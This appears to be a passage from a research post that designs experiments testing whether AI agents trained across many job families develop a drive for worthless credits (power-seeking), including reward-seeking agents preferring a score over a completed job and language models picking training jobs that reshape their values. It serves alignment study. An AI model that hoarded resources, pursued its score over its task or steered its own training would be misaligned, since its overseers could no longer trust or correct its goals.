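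The agents also need other values. In two families, customers sometimes pay too much, and training rewards the agent for returning the money. In two others it rewards accurate reports, and in two more it rewards testing code before delivery. This training should be identical for all groups, and the experimenters should rotate the families between agents so that the results don't depend on one kind of job.

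#### Measuring the drive

After training, the experimenters stop updating the network and close the shop permanently. They let the agent see over several jobs that credits no longer buy anything. Then they make gathering credits take up time that the job needs. To rule out habit or a mistaken belief, they should also offer credits in an unfamiliar form that takes planning to reach, with clear evidence that these are worthless too.

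The next experiment tests the drive for credits against the agent's other values. A customer overpays in credits, and the agent must return the extra credits or keep them. By varying the overpayment from 1 credit to 100, the experimenters can find the amount at which the agent switches, and so measure the drive's strength relative to its concern for customers. They would repeat this for accurate reports and tested code, first in familiar jobs and then in an eleventh family of jobs that the agent has never seen. Running each conflict before and after the shop closes would distinguish an agent that keeps credits to use them from one that keeps them for their own sake.

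Finally, the agent takes Turner's test for a reward optimizer, in which it chooses between a completed job and a score. The test is needed because an agent that cares about its task and one that cares about its score would both ignore worthless credits.

The positions make different predictions:

| Test | Broad drives take over | Context-bound values hold | Drives stay means | Reward-seeking wins |
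|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits become worthless | Agents keep gathering, most of all after training in ten families | Agents may keep gathering, at a modest sacrifice | Agents stop, whatever their training | Agents stop, because credits no longer raise the score |
| Worthless credits or another value, familiar jobs | Credits win more conflicts as breadth increases | The other value usually wins | The other value wins | The choice with the higher expected score wins |
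| The same conflict in a new family | Credits win most conflicts | The other value wins if the job resembles its training | The other value wins if it is active | The choice with the higher expected score wins |
| Completed job or score | No clear prediction | Usually the completed job | The completed job, if that is the final goal | The score |
| Larger models | Credits win more often | Values generalize better and hold more firmly | Agents stop sooner, because they plan better | More agents choose the score |

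Some of these entries are interpretations, because nobody has made predictions about this experiment. Turner, for example, expects a drive for power to appear but does not estimate how much an agent would sacrifice for it.

The results could also fall between the positions. If agents trained in ten families went out of their way to gather worthless credits but returned every overpayment, the drive would be a final goal without being dominant. If they kept overpayments only while the shop was open, credits could be dominant, but only as a means. If the three groups behaved alike when the number of rewards was equal, but differed when that number rose with breadth, then frequent reward would strengthen the drive, and breadth would matter only because it usually brings more reward.

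In the toy model, the drive's weight is 2.9 after training in two contexts, 3.7 after five and 4.0 after ten, so most of the increase in an experiment should come between two and five contexts. If the increase continued at the same pace up to ten, that would suggest the model leaves out something important, such as shared parts of a network learning faster as they grow.

#### From small agents to large ones

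Small agents would be a good start, because the experiment needs many agents. Changing only the random seed can reverse an agent's preferences, so comparing three or four agents would prove little. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours of processor time for each of their agents. At that rate, one version of the experiment, with 20 agents in each of the four groups, would take 2,400 hours on a single graphics processor of the kind they used, which is within reach of a university laboratory.

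The experimenters should also look inside the networks. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different goals. The predicted reward was highest at the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. In an agent trained on credits, the predicted reward might still rise with every credit after the agent had stopped gathering them, or the agent might keep gathering credits after the predicted reward had stopped rising with them.

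Small maze agents can't reflect on their values, so testing the last steps of the argument for dominance requires language models. Their training text already shapes how these models respond to money and power. Experimenters would therefore need to invent a resource with an unfamiliar name and test each model both before and after the new training. They could then let the model choose which jobs it trains on next. If Turner's diamond story is right, a model that mainly cares about customers should avoid jobs that would strengthen its drive for credits. If Ngo is right about how values merge, a model trained in ten families should also start to favor resources that never earned it any reward, such as computing time.
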